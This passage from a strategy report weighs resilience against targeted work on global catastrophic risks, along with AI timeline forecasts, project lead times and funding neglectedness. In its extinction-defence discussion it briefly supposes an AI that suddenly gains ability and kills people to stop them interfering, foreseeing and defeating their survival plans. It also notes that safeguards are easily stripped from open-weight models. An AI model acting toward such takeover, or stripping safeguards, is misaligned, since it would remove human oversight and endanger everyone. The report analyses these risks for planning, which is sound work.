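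The organisation also has a fund for donors who want to act sooner. Its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund granted $1.67 million to ten recipients in 2025, about 300 times as much, according to Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025). Some of that fund's work depends on acting quickly during international crises.

A sixth of one percent is far below even the simple rule's 2%, but that rule covers all patient donors together. A small fund can reasonably hold back while others spend faster than its managers would like. For AI, however, Cook and Corlouer found in 2022 that donors as a group were spending too slowly. The fund therefore makes more sense as a reserve against later or unforeseen dangers than as a way to prepare for AI that may arrive within a few years.

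Its managers also have to recognise an exceptional moment when it comes. Early in the Covid pandemic, Trammell thought patient donors should probably keep waiting, because most of the damage would be over within a few years and governments and other donors would willingly pay to reduce it. He wanted patient donors to wait for a crisis with unusually long-lasting effects, or until they were rich enough to do much more about the next pandemic.

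## The case for resilient public institutions

Unlike a patient fund, which can wait decades for the right crisis, a government has to deal with whatever happens this year. Many people who study disasters, few of them longtermists, think governments should put more effort into absorbing and correcting shocks than into predicting each one. In *'Longtermism'*, Steele (2022) notes that critics accuse longtermist philanthropy of favouring targeted projects against specific ills. She finds it quite plausible that strengthening shared institutions would better prepare the world for future challenges, including surprising ones.

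### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave this view its best-known form in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. He contrasted anticipation, which means preventing harm, with resilience, which means coping with harm afterwards and learning from it. He had already drawn the contrast in a letter about the Three Mile Island nuclear accident (Wildavsky 1979, in *Trial Without Error*). In it, he proposed guarding only against the most likely or most dangerous evils and dealing with the rest as they came. For energy policy, this meant keeping a variety of sources, so that nuclear power could fill the gap if a change in climate made solar power unreliable. He also wrote that relying on resilience alone would overload a society's ability to respond, so he saw a need to balance the two.

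*Risk and Safety*, by Wildavsky and Wildavsky, argues that anticipation works only if people know what the harm will be, how probable it is and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience requires much less foresight, but it requires a large stock of resources that people can turn to many purposes, such as organisational capacity, knowledge, wealth, energy and communication. These resources are very close to what this report means by general capacity.

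In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of the book, Short (1990) explains that Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people can predict a change well and also know what to do about it. If either condition fails, Wildavsky wanted more resilience and less anticipation.

A hypothetical example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a country faces 100 possible disasters, each with a 1% chance of happening in the next decade and each causing $100 billion in damage. Preventing any one of them costs $2 billion but saves only $1 billion on average, so none is worth preventing. An emergency service that halves the damage from any of them saves $50 billion on average, so it would be well worth funding at $20 billion.

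Suppose forecasters discover that ten of these disasters have a 9% chance each and the other 90 share the small remainder. Preventing those ten costs $20 billion and saves $90 billion, so anticipation is better. But if the preventive measures work only half the time, they save $45 billion, and the emergency service is again slightly better value. The country should then buy both, because the service would save a further $27.5 billion.

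American death rates partly support Wildavsky. Measles killed about 10 in every 100,000 Americans a year at the start of the twentieth century, but 0.3 by 1950, according to *Risk and Safety*. The measles vaccine wasn't introduced until 1963, so better living conditions and medical care probably explain most of the decline. The vaccine then prevented nearly all the remaining deaths.

Wildavsky had little faith in public agencies. He thought the best way to build up resources was through markets, where many people try things and drop what fails. Short replied that health had improved partly because of public monitoring of disease, which needed more active governments than Wildavsky seemed willing to accept. Short also pointed out that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only just discovered, and that discovering them makes both prevention and recovery easier. He also thought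 trial and error could be unfair, because the people who suffer from an error are often not the people who gain from the experiment. These are good reasons to give public institutions a larger role than Wildavsky did, and they are compatible with his point about the limits of prediction.

### General and specified resilience

Ecologists further distinguish specified resilience from general resilience, as Carl Folke and colleagues do in a 2010 paper excerpted in the collection *Community Resilience to Climate Change*. Specified resilience is the ability of a particular part of a system to withstand a particular kind of shock, and a sea wall adds to it. A well-run government with money in reserve adds to general resilience, which covers shocks of every kind, including completely new ones.

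Folke and colleagues warn that strengthening a system against one shock can weaken it against others. They cite the theory of highly optimised tolerance, according to which systems that become very robust to frequent disturbances necessarily become fragile to rare ones. Their example is travel in Europe, which came to rely more on aircraft and less on international land and sea routes. When ash from an Icelandic volcano made it unsafe for passenger jets to fly in 2010, the rest of the network was a poor substitute.

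Carpenter, Arrow and colleagues (2012) describe a more serious case in *General Resilience to Cope with Extreme Events*. On Japan's coast, engineers had built sea walls for waves of up to 5.7 metres, and nuclear plants had backup generators in places that would stay dry if the walls kept the water out. In 2011 a 14-metre tsunami came over the walls and shut the generators down.

Confidence in the wall left the generators exposed, but a specific precaution, such as putting them on higher ground, would also have helped. The case is therefore better evidence against trusting a single forecast than against preparing for tsunamis. Both examples show that protection against one shock can create weakness elsewhere, but they don't establish the theory's stronger claim that it must.

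Carpenter and colleagues list nine conditions that support general resilience: diversity, modularity, openness, reserves, feedbacks, nestedness, monitoring, leadership and trust. Diversity helps because when one part fails, another can do its job. Modularity means dividing a system so that damage can't spread, as firebreaks do in a forest and quarantines do in an epidemic. Nestedness means having local, national and international bodies that each handle problems at their own scale and can back one another up.

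Some of these conditions conflict. Openness lets a country trade and get help from its neighbours, but it also lets a banking collapse spread across borders. *No Place to Hide?* examined which places could best withstand nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, cyberattacks, pandemics and other global catastrophes, and found none that was resilient to all of them. Australia did well in the widest range of scenarios, but it would still need international trade and cooperation. So general resilience is a matter of degree, like general capacity as a whole.

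General resilience is also hard to budget for. Carpenter and colleagues accept that specific steps are difficult to define for such a broad aim, so they offer conditions instead. A finance minister can check whether a sea wall is 14 metres high, but has no comparable way to check whether the country has enough trust or diversity.

### All-hazards planning

Emergency planners have a more practical version of the same idea, called all-hazards planning. An earthquake, a chemical fire and an epidemic have different causes, but each requires officials to warn the public, treat casualties and decide who is in charge. A government can plan and rehearse these common tasks once, instead of writing a complete plan for every danger.

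Planners still need to think about particular dangers. They usually divide their work into mitigation, preparedness, response and recovery. During mitigation, according to *The Rise of Resilience*, a community replaces its common-sense awareness of past disasters with a systematic assessment of the risks it faces.

The United States combines a general plan with plans for specific risks. Its National Response Framework, last revised in 2019, divides federal help into 15 functions, including transport, communications, firefighting and public health, and assigns each a coordinating agency. Separate annexes cover dangers that need special arrangements, such as biological incidents, radiation releases and long power cuts. After an accident at a nuclear plant, agencies would provide transport, shelter and medical care for people leaving the area under the general functions. The nuclear annex would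 cover who measures the contamination and who advises on it. The annex can be fairly short because the general plan covers everything else.

Households can prepare in the same way. In March 2025 the European Commission asked people in the European Union to keep enough supplies for at least 72 hours (De Backer 2026, *Resilience without limits*). In a video, the commissioner responsible packed a bag with food, water, a torch, a radio, cash and medicine, all of which would be useful after a flood, a cyberattack or a military attack.

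All-hazards plans usually cover many kinds of disaster but only a limited range of sizes. A three-day supply of food would make almost no difference if dust from an asteroid impact ruined harvests for years. Most plans also assume that undamaged regions can send help to damaged ones. In a global disaster, every region needs help at once, as in early 2020, when governments competed for the same masks. A government that wants its general plan to cover existential risks has to add measures that ordinary disasters would never justify, such as ways to produce food without normal harvests.

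### Adapting to AI

Bernardi and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about AI in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They observe that many approaches to AI risk involve finding dangerous capabilities and then changing how companies develop or release them. They propose that society should also adapt, so that AI with a given set of capabilities does less harm. Adaptation is a cycle of identifying a risk, working out a response and putting it into practice, and a society becomes more resilient as it gets better at this.

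The responses include avoiding a harmful use of AI, defending against it and remedying the damage. A newsletter essay about the paper gives two examples of remedies. If terrorists use AI to shut down a power grid, engineers need to know how to restart it from nothing. If fake videos decide an election, the country needs to be willing to hold the vote again. Both remedies would also be useful after disasters unrelated to AI, so they are forms of general capacity.

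One reason to adapt is that developers can't rely on keeping dangerous capabilities away from everyone. According to *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, some developers release models without safeguards, and users can cheaply remove the safeguards from other models. Removing them is easiest with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It is also hard to block a harmful ability without losing a useful one. For example, attackers and defenders use the same skill to find weaknesses in software.

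Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, go further and call for a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one. They consider resilience the most neglected of these and think it must become central. In their view, people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle pay too little attention to institutions. This includes both people who run AI companies and people who want to slow those companies down. Others treat existing institutions as fixed and try to protect them from AI. Kapoor and colleagues think institutions provide stability but need serious reform. In medicine, for instance, they would ask how to speed up clinical trials, since AI may find new drugs much faster than regulators can approve them.

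They made the claim about neglect while launching STABL, a nonprofit that will study this subject, so they have some interest in that claim being true. Other organisations are taking up the subject. The research institute RAND (2026) argued in *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* that resilience should be the central goal of public policy on AI. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) proposed a resilience agenda for American critical infrastructure, where they think AI use is growing faster than the ability to guard against its risks.

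The case for resilience depends heavily on how fast AI transforms society. Kapoor and colleagues think the pace will be limited because people and organisations change more slowly than AI. That would give institutions time to notice harm and correct it, but institutions that change slowly are also slow to build defences. A water company that needs ten years to start using AI may need just as long to protect itself from attackers who use it, and the attackers don't have to wait. Resilience to AI is therefore most promising where institutions can prepare before the danger becomes serious, as engineers can by practising a grid restart.

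### Disasters that leave nobody to learn

Resilience depends on surviving a failure and learning from it, but nobody would be left to learn from human extinction. Bostrom made this objection in 2002, arguing that trial and error can't work against existential risks. Wildavsky and Weiner had recognized part of the problem in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), where they wrote that if the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they couldn't recover. But they added that the list of imaginable disasters is potentially endless, so a society could exhaust itself preparing for ones that never come.

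Wildavsky argued that a whole system stays stable because its parts take risks and sometimes fail, which he called the rule of sacrifice. One company can go bankrupt, for example, while its competitors learn from its mistakes and the economy carries on. This requires some parts to survive, so his theory stops working for an existential catastrophe, in which the whole system fails.

But a disaster has to get through several stages before it kills everyone. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. This sense of resilience is narrower than Wildavsky's. Much of what Wildavsky and Kapoor and colleagues call resilience belongs to the response layer.

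Let c be the probability that a danger gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe. Let g be the probability that this catastrophe then becomes global, and e the probability that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. The probability of extinction from that danger is

p = c × g × e

If c is 20%, g is 10% and e is 5%, then p is 0.1%. Halving any of the three halves p, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend asking which is easiest to halve. A cut of one percentage point has a larger effect when the probability is smaller. Lowering c from 20% to 19% reduces p by a twentieth, whereas lowering e from 5% to 4% reduces it by a fifth.

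They conclude that a large enough budget should usually cover all three layers, because the easiest improvements in any one of them run out. A small budget may run out before those improvements do, in which case it should go to the layer where it does the most good. It makes little sense to spend on a layer that almost certainly can't stop the danger.

How much the response layer can do depends on how a disaster grows, as four of their examples show.

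| Danger | How it becomes global | Room to respond once it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid that causes years of winter | All at once, on impact | Almost none |
| Nuclear war after a false alarm | A few people set off a very large attack | Little, unless someone can block a key step |
| Engineered pandemic | Through many rounds of infection | A good deal, if doctors detect it early |
| AI that suddenly improves and kills people to stop them interfering | One large jump in ability, or very rapid growth | Little or none |

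The objection is strong for the asteroid. Governments would learn from the impact too late to limit the damage, so g is close to 100%. They should instead do the risk-specific work of looking for asteroids and developing ways to deflect them, and also secure food supplies for the survivors. Food reserves are a form of general capacity, so general capacity still helps in the last layer.

The objection is much weaker for a pandemic, because officials can act while it is still spreading. If cases double every five days, a laboratory network that alerts them 15 days sooner leaves them with an eighth as many cases to contain. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend detecting damage early, keeping response teams and plans ready, and making sure the disaster can't disable the response. A plan for a power cut, for example, should also be kept on paper.

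Health agencies can learn much of this from ordinary outbreaks. *Extinction of the human species* argues more generally that a civilisation that deals well with lesser catastrophes will have better resources, coordination and foresight if it ever faces one that could end it. This seems right for dangers that grow in familiar ways. The argument is weaker for a virus that spreads for months before anyone falls ill, because an agency used to ordinary outbreaks might look for the wrong signs.

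AI poses both kinds of risk. If criminals use it in a growing series of cyberattacks, governments can respond to the early ones and prepare for later ones, as Bernardi and colleagues propose. The sudden takeover in the table leaves no such opportunity. An AI that intends to kill everyone may also foresee people's survival plans and defeat them, which an asteroid can't do. Protection against this danger depends almost entirely on prevention, and general institutions help mainly by making people more likely to find the problem and agree to act before anyone builds such a system.

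Institutions can also weaken every layer at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "risk factors" for conditions, such as bad global governance, that make many dangers harder to stop without threatening extinction themselves. A regional war could be a risk factor if it prevented countries from cooperating against a pandemic. They compare this with the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which a terrorist attack at one airport diverted aircraft to another. The second airport became so crowded that planes had to taxi on the runway, and two of them collided.

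A reform that made a danger 10% less likely to pass each of the three layers would cut its probability of causing extinction by about 27%, since 0.9³ is roughly 0.73. A targeted project that halved the probability at one layer would reduce that danger more. But the reform might have the same effect on many dangers, if nobody misuses the stronger institutions. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether an extra dollar does more good when spent on one risk, on a group of similar risks or on the conditions that affect them all.

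## How much time there is before the main risks arrive

A treaty that takes ten years to negotiate can't help with a danger that arrives in five. Many kinds of general capacity also take about a decade to build, so their value depends on when the main dangers will come. Some dangers are about equally likely every year and others grow from decade to decade, but most of the danger from AI may come in one short period.

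### Steady, growing and one-off dangers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks from transition risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain situation, so it adds up for as long as the situation lasts. A large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is one more year for it to happen. A transition risk comes from moving into a new situation, such as a world with transformative AI. Its size depends mainly on how well people manage the change, and waiting longer beforehand doesn't increase it. Climate change fits neither description well, because the damage in a typical year keeps growing as greenhouse gases build up.

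Suppose a project meant to protect people over the next hundred years takes 12 years to become useful. If the yearly risk is constant, 88% of the total risk still lies ahead when the project is ready. If the yearly risk starts at zero and rises in a straight line, nearly 99% lies ahead, because only (12/100)², or 1.4%, has passed. If all the risk comes from a single event, the project can help only if it is ready before that event.

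Asteroids therefore leave time to build almost any kind of capacity, including new telescopes and agreements about which country may deflect one. Climate change leaves time to train engineers and rebuild power grids, though cutting emissions is more urgent, since carbon dioxide released now will warm the planet for centuries. Natural epidemics will keep occurring, and engineered ones become more likely as the tools spread, so a laboratory network that takes three years to build will still be ready before most of the danger arrives. AI is the only one of these risks for which the choice between quick and slow capacity depends heavily on a forecast.

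### Forecasts of transformative AI

Ord calls AI transformative once it could take over the world if its goals were wrong and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for this is 2038. Writing in March 2026, he gives a 10% chance that it comes within 3 years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 100. He thinks everyone should have a similarly broad forecast, because someone with a narrow one has to assume that equally well-informed people who disagree are almost certainly wrong. Most experts' forecasts are also broad. The research group Epoch AI summarised the leading ones in 2023, and in every case the central 80% of the probability covered at least 50 years.

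One of Ord's examples was Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Early in 2026, his median date for AI that matches the top human experts at virtually all mental work was 2030. Ord also cited Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median date for AI that can do all remote work was 2045.

Kokotajlo's forecast is now out of date. In November 2026 the AI testing organisation METR published a report on Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks there, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They found that Anthropic was making progress on well-specified tests roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI.

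Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, revised its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather use it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

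From METR's figures, they estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. They then projected the trend in several ways. One projection extends the recent growth of AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running, in a straight line and reaches a superhuman AI researcher in the second half of 2027. Another extends the trend in workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up and gives mid-2028. The full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027, or later if the runs must also match the slower progress of May.

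These dates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because most start from figures about one company. Anthropic also removed the most important evidence from METR's public report, arguing that it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check much of it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reads the same evidence more cautiously. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

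| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can replace the best AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | AI that can replace the best AI researchers | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
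| Kokotajlo (superseded) | Early 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all mental work | Median 2030 |
| Ord | March 2026 | AI that could take over the world and is doubling the rate of progress | Median 2038 |
| Erdil | 2025 | AI that can do all remote work | Median 2045 |

The forecasts are for different milestones, which explains some of the spread but not most of it. They also change quickly. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter forecasts. Less than three months later, Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. A funder who began a three-year project in August because of the old median now has good reason to doubt that it will finish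 in time.

The recent record favours the shorter forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, but AI experts and Todd himself underestimated it too. The heads of AI companies were almost the only people who overestimated it, and only slightly. What they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. But 18 months is a short test for forecasts that run for decades.

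The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the forecasts with the shortest timelines rely too much on neat benchmark tasks. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show that the longest real tasks AI can complete are much shorter than those forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI finishes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the speed-up, so he and METR could both be right about the companies they studied.

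This evidence supports a substantial chance that AI takes over most AI research in 2027 or 2028, and a substantial chance that it doesn't do so until the 2030s. Ord's estimate of a 10% chance in the first three years predates METR's report and now looks low. His advice to keep a broad forecast is better supported, since even Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives after 2027.

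### If institutions set the pace

Even if AI keeps improving quickly, as Kapoor and colleagues expect, slow-changing institutions may delay its effects on society. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. The researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

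In his interview with Wiblin, Ord compared a new superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate, who might be the best applicant for any entry-level job but still couldn't run Apple. He argued that some skills come from living through a business cycle or earning colleagues' trust, and that even a thousand copies of an AI can't experience events that haven't happened yet. He guessed that a superintelligence could take from six months to 20 years to become competent in a senior role, depending on the job.

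If they are right, there is much more time to build some kinds of capacity than the forecasts for AI research suggest. A government that wants to retrain workers or reform medical regulation may have a decade even if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027. But a misaligned AI could become dangerous before hospitals and law firms adopt it. Mowshowitz distinguishes between the date when AI gains an ability, the date when it changes the physical world, and the date after which people can no longer change the outcome. The third date is the deadline for preventing a takeover, and it could come before most people notice much difference at work.

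Kapoor and colleagues' view is therefore a reason to expect more time mainly where people still run the institutions in question. Someone who expects superintelligence to get around slow institutions will think those institutions add very little time.

### What a slow project is still worth

Ord estimates that a book with a five-year lead time keeps about 80% of its value, but this depends on his own forecast. With Kokotajlo's old median of 2030, a book begun in early 2026 would have kept only about half its value. With the November forecast it keeps even less, because the forecast chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 is 35–65%, and the book wouldn't have its effect until the end of 2031.

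The forecast doesn't give yearly chances after 2027. The last column of this table assumes 20% a year for projects that start now, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Time until the project is useful | Value kept on Ord's forecast | Value kept on the November forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | More than 90% | 35–65% |
| 3 years, such as new laboratories | About 90% | 22–42% |
| 5 years, such as a book | About 80% | 14–27% |
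| 12 years, such as a slow treaty | About 50% | 3–6% |

Someone who gives the two forecasts equal weight would expect a book to lose about half its value, which matches the larger of the two losses Ord mentioned to Wiblin.

A quick project may also come too late, so slow projects compare better than the last column suggests. On the November forecast, a five-year project keeps about 41% as much of its value as a one-year project, so it is the better choice if, timing aside, it would do at least two and a half times as much good. A 12-year project would have to do almost 12 times as much. Some books and new research fields are that much better than the alternatives, but most aren't. Ord guessed that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. On the November forecast, the proportion would be a good deal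 lower.

He accepted that early direct work is also more valuable because it is more neglected, and thought this sometimes mattered more than the risk of finishing too late. A reader of the essay, who put a 50% chance on fully automated AI research within five years, added that people can aim work at an early scenario more precisely because less will have changed by then. The reader also thought that work for early scenarios usually stays useful if AI comes late, while work for late scenarios is less likely to help if AI comes early.

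This seems right for research on present AI systems, and for money and people brought in by a sense of urgency. It is less true of plans that depend on who holds power today. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not exist nine years before Ord wrote. By 2035 there may be different leading companies, a war over Taiwan, or unemployment high enough to change what voters will accept. He therefore advised people who take late scenarios seriously to rely less on the details of the present, and not to compromise their values to please whoever now runs a company or a government. General capacity suits late scenarios well, because a respected institution can work with whichever government is in office.

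### What a safe future would be worth

People who want to protect the distant future should also care how good that future would be if AI doesn't take over. In the Forethought note, MacAskill and Taylor estimated its value in scenarios where AI research is automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045. On their scale, 0 is the value of a future after an AI takeover and 1 is the value of the best achievable future.

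They assumed that nearly all the expected value comes from the chance of a future close to the best. Four kinds of failure in the next century would make such a future very unlikely. Each author estimated the chance of avoiding each failure, assuming the earlier ones had been avoided, and multiplied the four chances together.

| Chance of success | Taylor: 2027 | Taylor: 2035 | Taylor: 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | MacAskill: 2035 | MacAskill: 2045 |
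|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding an extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Power going to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Reflecting well and combining different values | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

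Taylor's first figure shows how they built these estimates. In the 2027 scenario, Taylor gave the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive lead over the rest of the world and a 22% chance of a coup if it did, for a risk of about 19%. They gave China a 10% chance of such a lead, with about a 50% chance that extreme concentration of power would follow, which adds 5%. That leaves a roughly 76% chance of avoiding both. In the 2035 scenario, the US risk falls to 5.5% and the Chinese risk rises to 15%, so the total changes little, but most of it now comes from China.

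MacAskill's totals are much lower, mainly because he is far less confident that anyone with good enough values will end up in power. But the choice between scenarios depends only on the ratios. By both sets of estimates, the future is worth most in the 2035 scenario. Most of its advantage over the 2027 one comes from the last two failures, though both authors thought power in few hands would make good values less likely. The 2045 scenario suffers mostly from the growing influence of authoritarian governments. (Taylor's four chances for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, which would put the 2035 future 75% ahead of it rather than the published 93%.)

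So cutting the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario is worth as much as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 one. The note sets aside how likely each scenario is, and disagreement about that usually affects the choice far more than the estimates of the future's value do. Someone who gives the 2027 scenario a 50% chance and the 2035 one 20% should prefer early work even if it cuts the risk by only about 60% as much as later work does. If the chances are 10% and 30%, early work has to cut the risk four or five times as much to be the better choice.

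MacAskill and Taylor give another reason for advising funders to focus on later scenarios than experienced researchers should. In a later and slower transition, funders may be able to pay for large numbers of human-controlled AI systems that do research at about human level, and so spend far more money well. For people who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover, they tentatively suggest preparing for dates around 2045. Such improvements matter only if humanity avoids a takeover, which they think is more likely with more time.

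### What people can leave to later AI

People may need to prepare much less now if AI can soon do the work for them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) sets out this argument before criticising it. On this view, alignment is the only problem that needs work now, because a badly misaligned superintelligence would take over and make all other preparation irrelevant, while people could ask an aligned one to solve the remaining problems.

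They accept that the argument applies to some work. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, someone who searches for new drugs by hand today affects only the few years before that happens. They would also leave most work on nanotechnology until later, though they want a few people to become experts in it now. But they give several reasons why other work can't wait.

Some dangers will arrive before AI can deal with them. A small group might use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country, which is surely easier than an AI doing so without human allies. If the group succeeds, a later superintelligence can't restore the balance, because the same group will control it. AI may also become good at misleading the public before it becomes good at helping people detect deception.

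Other opportunities close early. Governments are setting rules for autonomous weapons now, and they may make major new agreements about outer space around 2027. The last significant space treaty has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Treaties may take years to negotiate, however clever the negotiators' advisers are. Elected leaders usually serve for several years, so today's choices help decide who will be in charge when superintelligence arrives.

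Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligence, one with a 20% chance of winning and the other with 80%, and the winner would control all the world's resources. Suppose also that each country values a share of those resources at the square root of the share. A guaranteed fifth is then worth about 0.45 to the weaker country, compared with 0.2 for racing, and a guaranteed four-fifths is worth about 0.89 to the stronger one, compared with 0.8. Both therefore gain by agreeing in advance to split the resources. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that making such an agreement binding is very hard.

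People can also prepare to use later AI well. Civil servants who handle sensitive material often can't easily use the strongest models, and new procurement rules could take a long time to agree, so MacAskill and Moorhouse would start changing those rules and training staff now. They would also build AI tools for checking arguments and making forecasts. They consider this form of general capacity especially promising because it would improve decisions about many dangers at once, including dangers nobody has thought of.

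This argument favours some kinds of capacity over others. If AI soon does research better than people, someone who finishes a doctorate in 2031 may add little to research, although a minister may still want a trusted person to explain the results. Public trust, legal powers and working relations between governments should keep more of their value, because superintelligence can't supply them quickly.

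Some capacity is useful only for a limited time. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that AI researchers have influence because companies need them, and suggest that researchers form a union that would refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. Researchers will lose most of this influence once AI can do their jobs, which may happen in 2027 if Lifland and colleagues are right.

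Anyone who plans to leave work to later AI has to be able to trust that AI. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, alignment work has to come first, even for someone who would leave everything else to AI.

### Making more time

People can also change when the risks arrive. Lifland and colleagues' forecast holds only if nobody slows AI development, and they call for companies to pause together and then for an international agreement. A reader of Ord's essay complained that the field does too much work on alignment and too little on delaying advanced AI. A delay is more valuable the sooner advanced AI is due, because researchers are less likely to solve alignment in time.

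MacAskill and Moorhouse describe three ways to slow the most dangerous period. A country with a long lead could slow down and still stay ahead. Governments could require safety tests before release, though they would probably need an international agreement to stop development moving elsewhere. The third way is to speed up AI research now, which would leave fewer easy improvements for AI to find later and so make progress less abrupt. This would also bring the transition closer, so it suits people who worry more about the speed of change than about its date.

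Ord told Wiblin that he prefers a moratorium to a pause, because under a moratorium development would resume only if people decided there was a compelling case for it. He thought a moratorium might fail if chips kept piling up, or if many companies waited just below the permitted level, ready to race when it ended.

A delay also leaves people exposed to the steady and growing dangers for longer. MacAskill and Taylor thought this added risk could be unusually high in the last years before superintelligence, when AI may make engineered pandemics easier to cause before it makes them easier to stop. Suppose those other dangers add up to a 0.2% chance of an existential catastrophe each year until advanced AI helps to control them. A ten-year delay then adds about 2 percentage points of risk, so it is worthwhile if people use the time to reduce the risk from AI from, say, 10% to less than about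 8%. Ten years is long enough to train new researchers and set up an international inspectorate, so capacity that takes years to build is worth much more to someone who expects a delay to succeed.

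## How neglected each kind of work is and how to split a budget

The good an extra dollar does also depends on how much other people already spend. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord used this to argue for targeted work. According to the EA Forum entry on the subject, he pointed out that broad work receives tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted work, and he thought a gap that large outweighs most reasonable disagreements about which kind is better. By this argument, even people who rate broad work highly should give their next dollar to targeted work.

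Suppose broad work receives 20,000 times as much funding as targeted work. With logarithmic returns, an extra dollar of broad work is as good as an extra dollar of targeted work only if broad work would be 20,000 times as valuable per dollar at equal funding, which few people believe. The case for targeted work is still strong if returns diminish more slowly. If marginal value falls with the square root of total spending, broad work would have to be about 140 times as valuable. Targeted spending has grown since 2020, but even a tenfold increase would leave a factor of 2,000 under logarithmic returns. This reasoning applies only to the next dollar, because each extra dollar of targeted work does less good as spending on it grows.

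### Crowded and neglected kinds of broad work

The weak point in Ord's argument is that the category "broad" covers very different kinds of work, including both education, which is crowded, and long-range forecasting, for which Greaves and Tarsney made an exception. To improve forecasting, they suggest training more professional forecasters, building better systems for directing their work, and putting the results to practical use. School budgets make up so much of the spending on broad work that the total is almost no guide to whether a forecasting institute needs money.

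Targeted work varies just as much in how neglected it is. Efforts against climate change receive far more money than efforts against biological weapons, and Ord noted that the international body responsible for the ban on those weapons had a smaller annual budget than an average McDonald's restaurant.

A better test is whether money for one project uses up the best opportunities for another. Hiring more primary school teachers doesn't use up the opportunities in long-range forecasting, so a donor should count the two separately. But a project isn't neglected just because its label is narrow. A charity that teaches critical thinking to prepare voters for catastrophes isn't in a neglected field if ordinary schools already teach most of the same things.

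A field may also receive little money because nobody knows how to do the work well. *A critique of The Precipice* (Sarah Weiler and three co-authors, 2022) argues that there is no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead. If that is right, long-range forecasting is neglected but very difficult, and a donor should fund research on how to do it before paying for a large institute.

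### What funders currently spend

Philanthropic spending on targeted work is growing quickly. Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, directed more than $1 billion across all its causes in 2025. Its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

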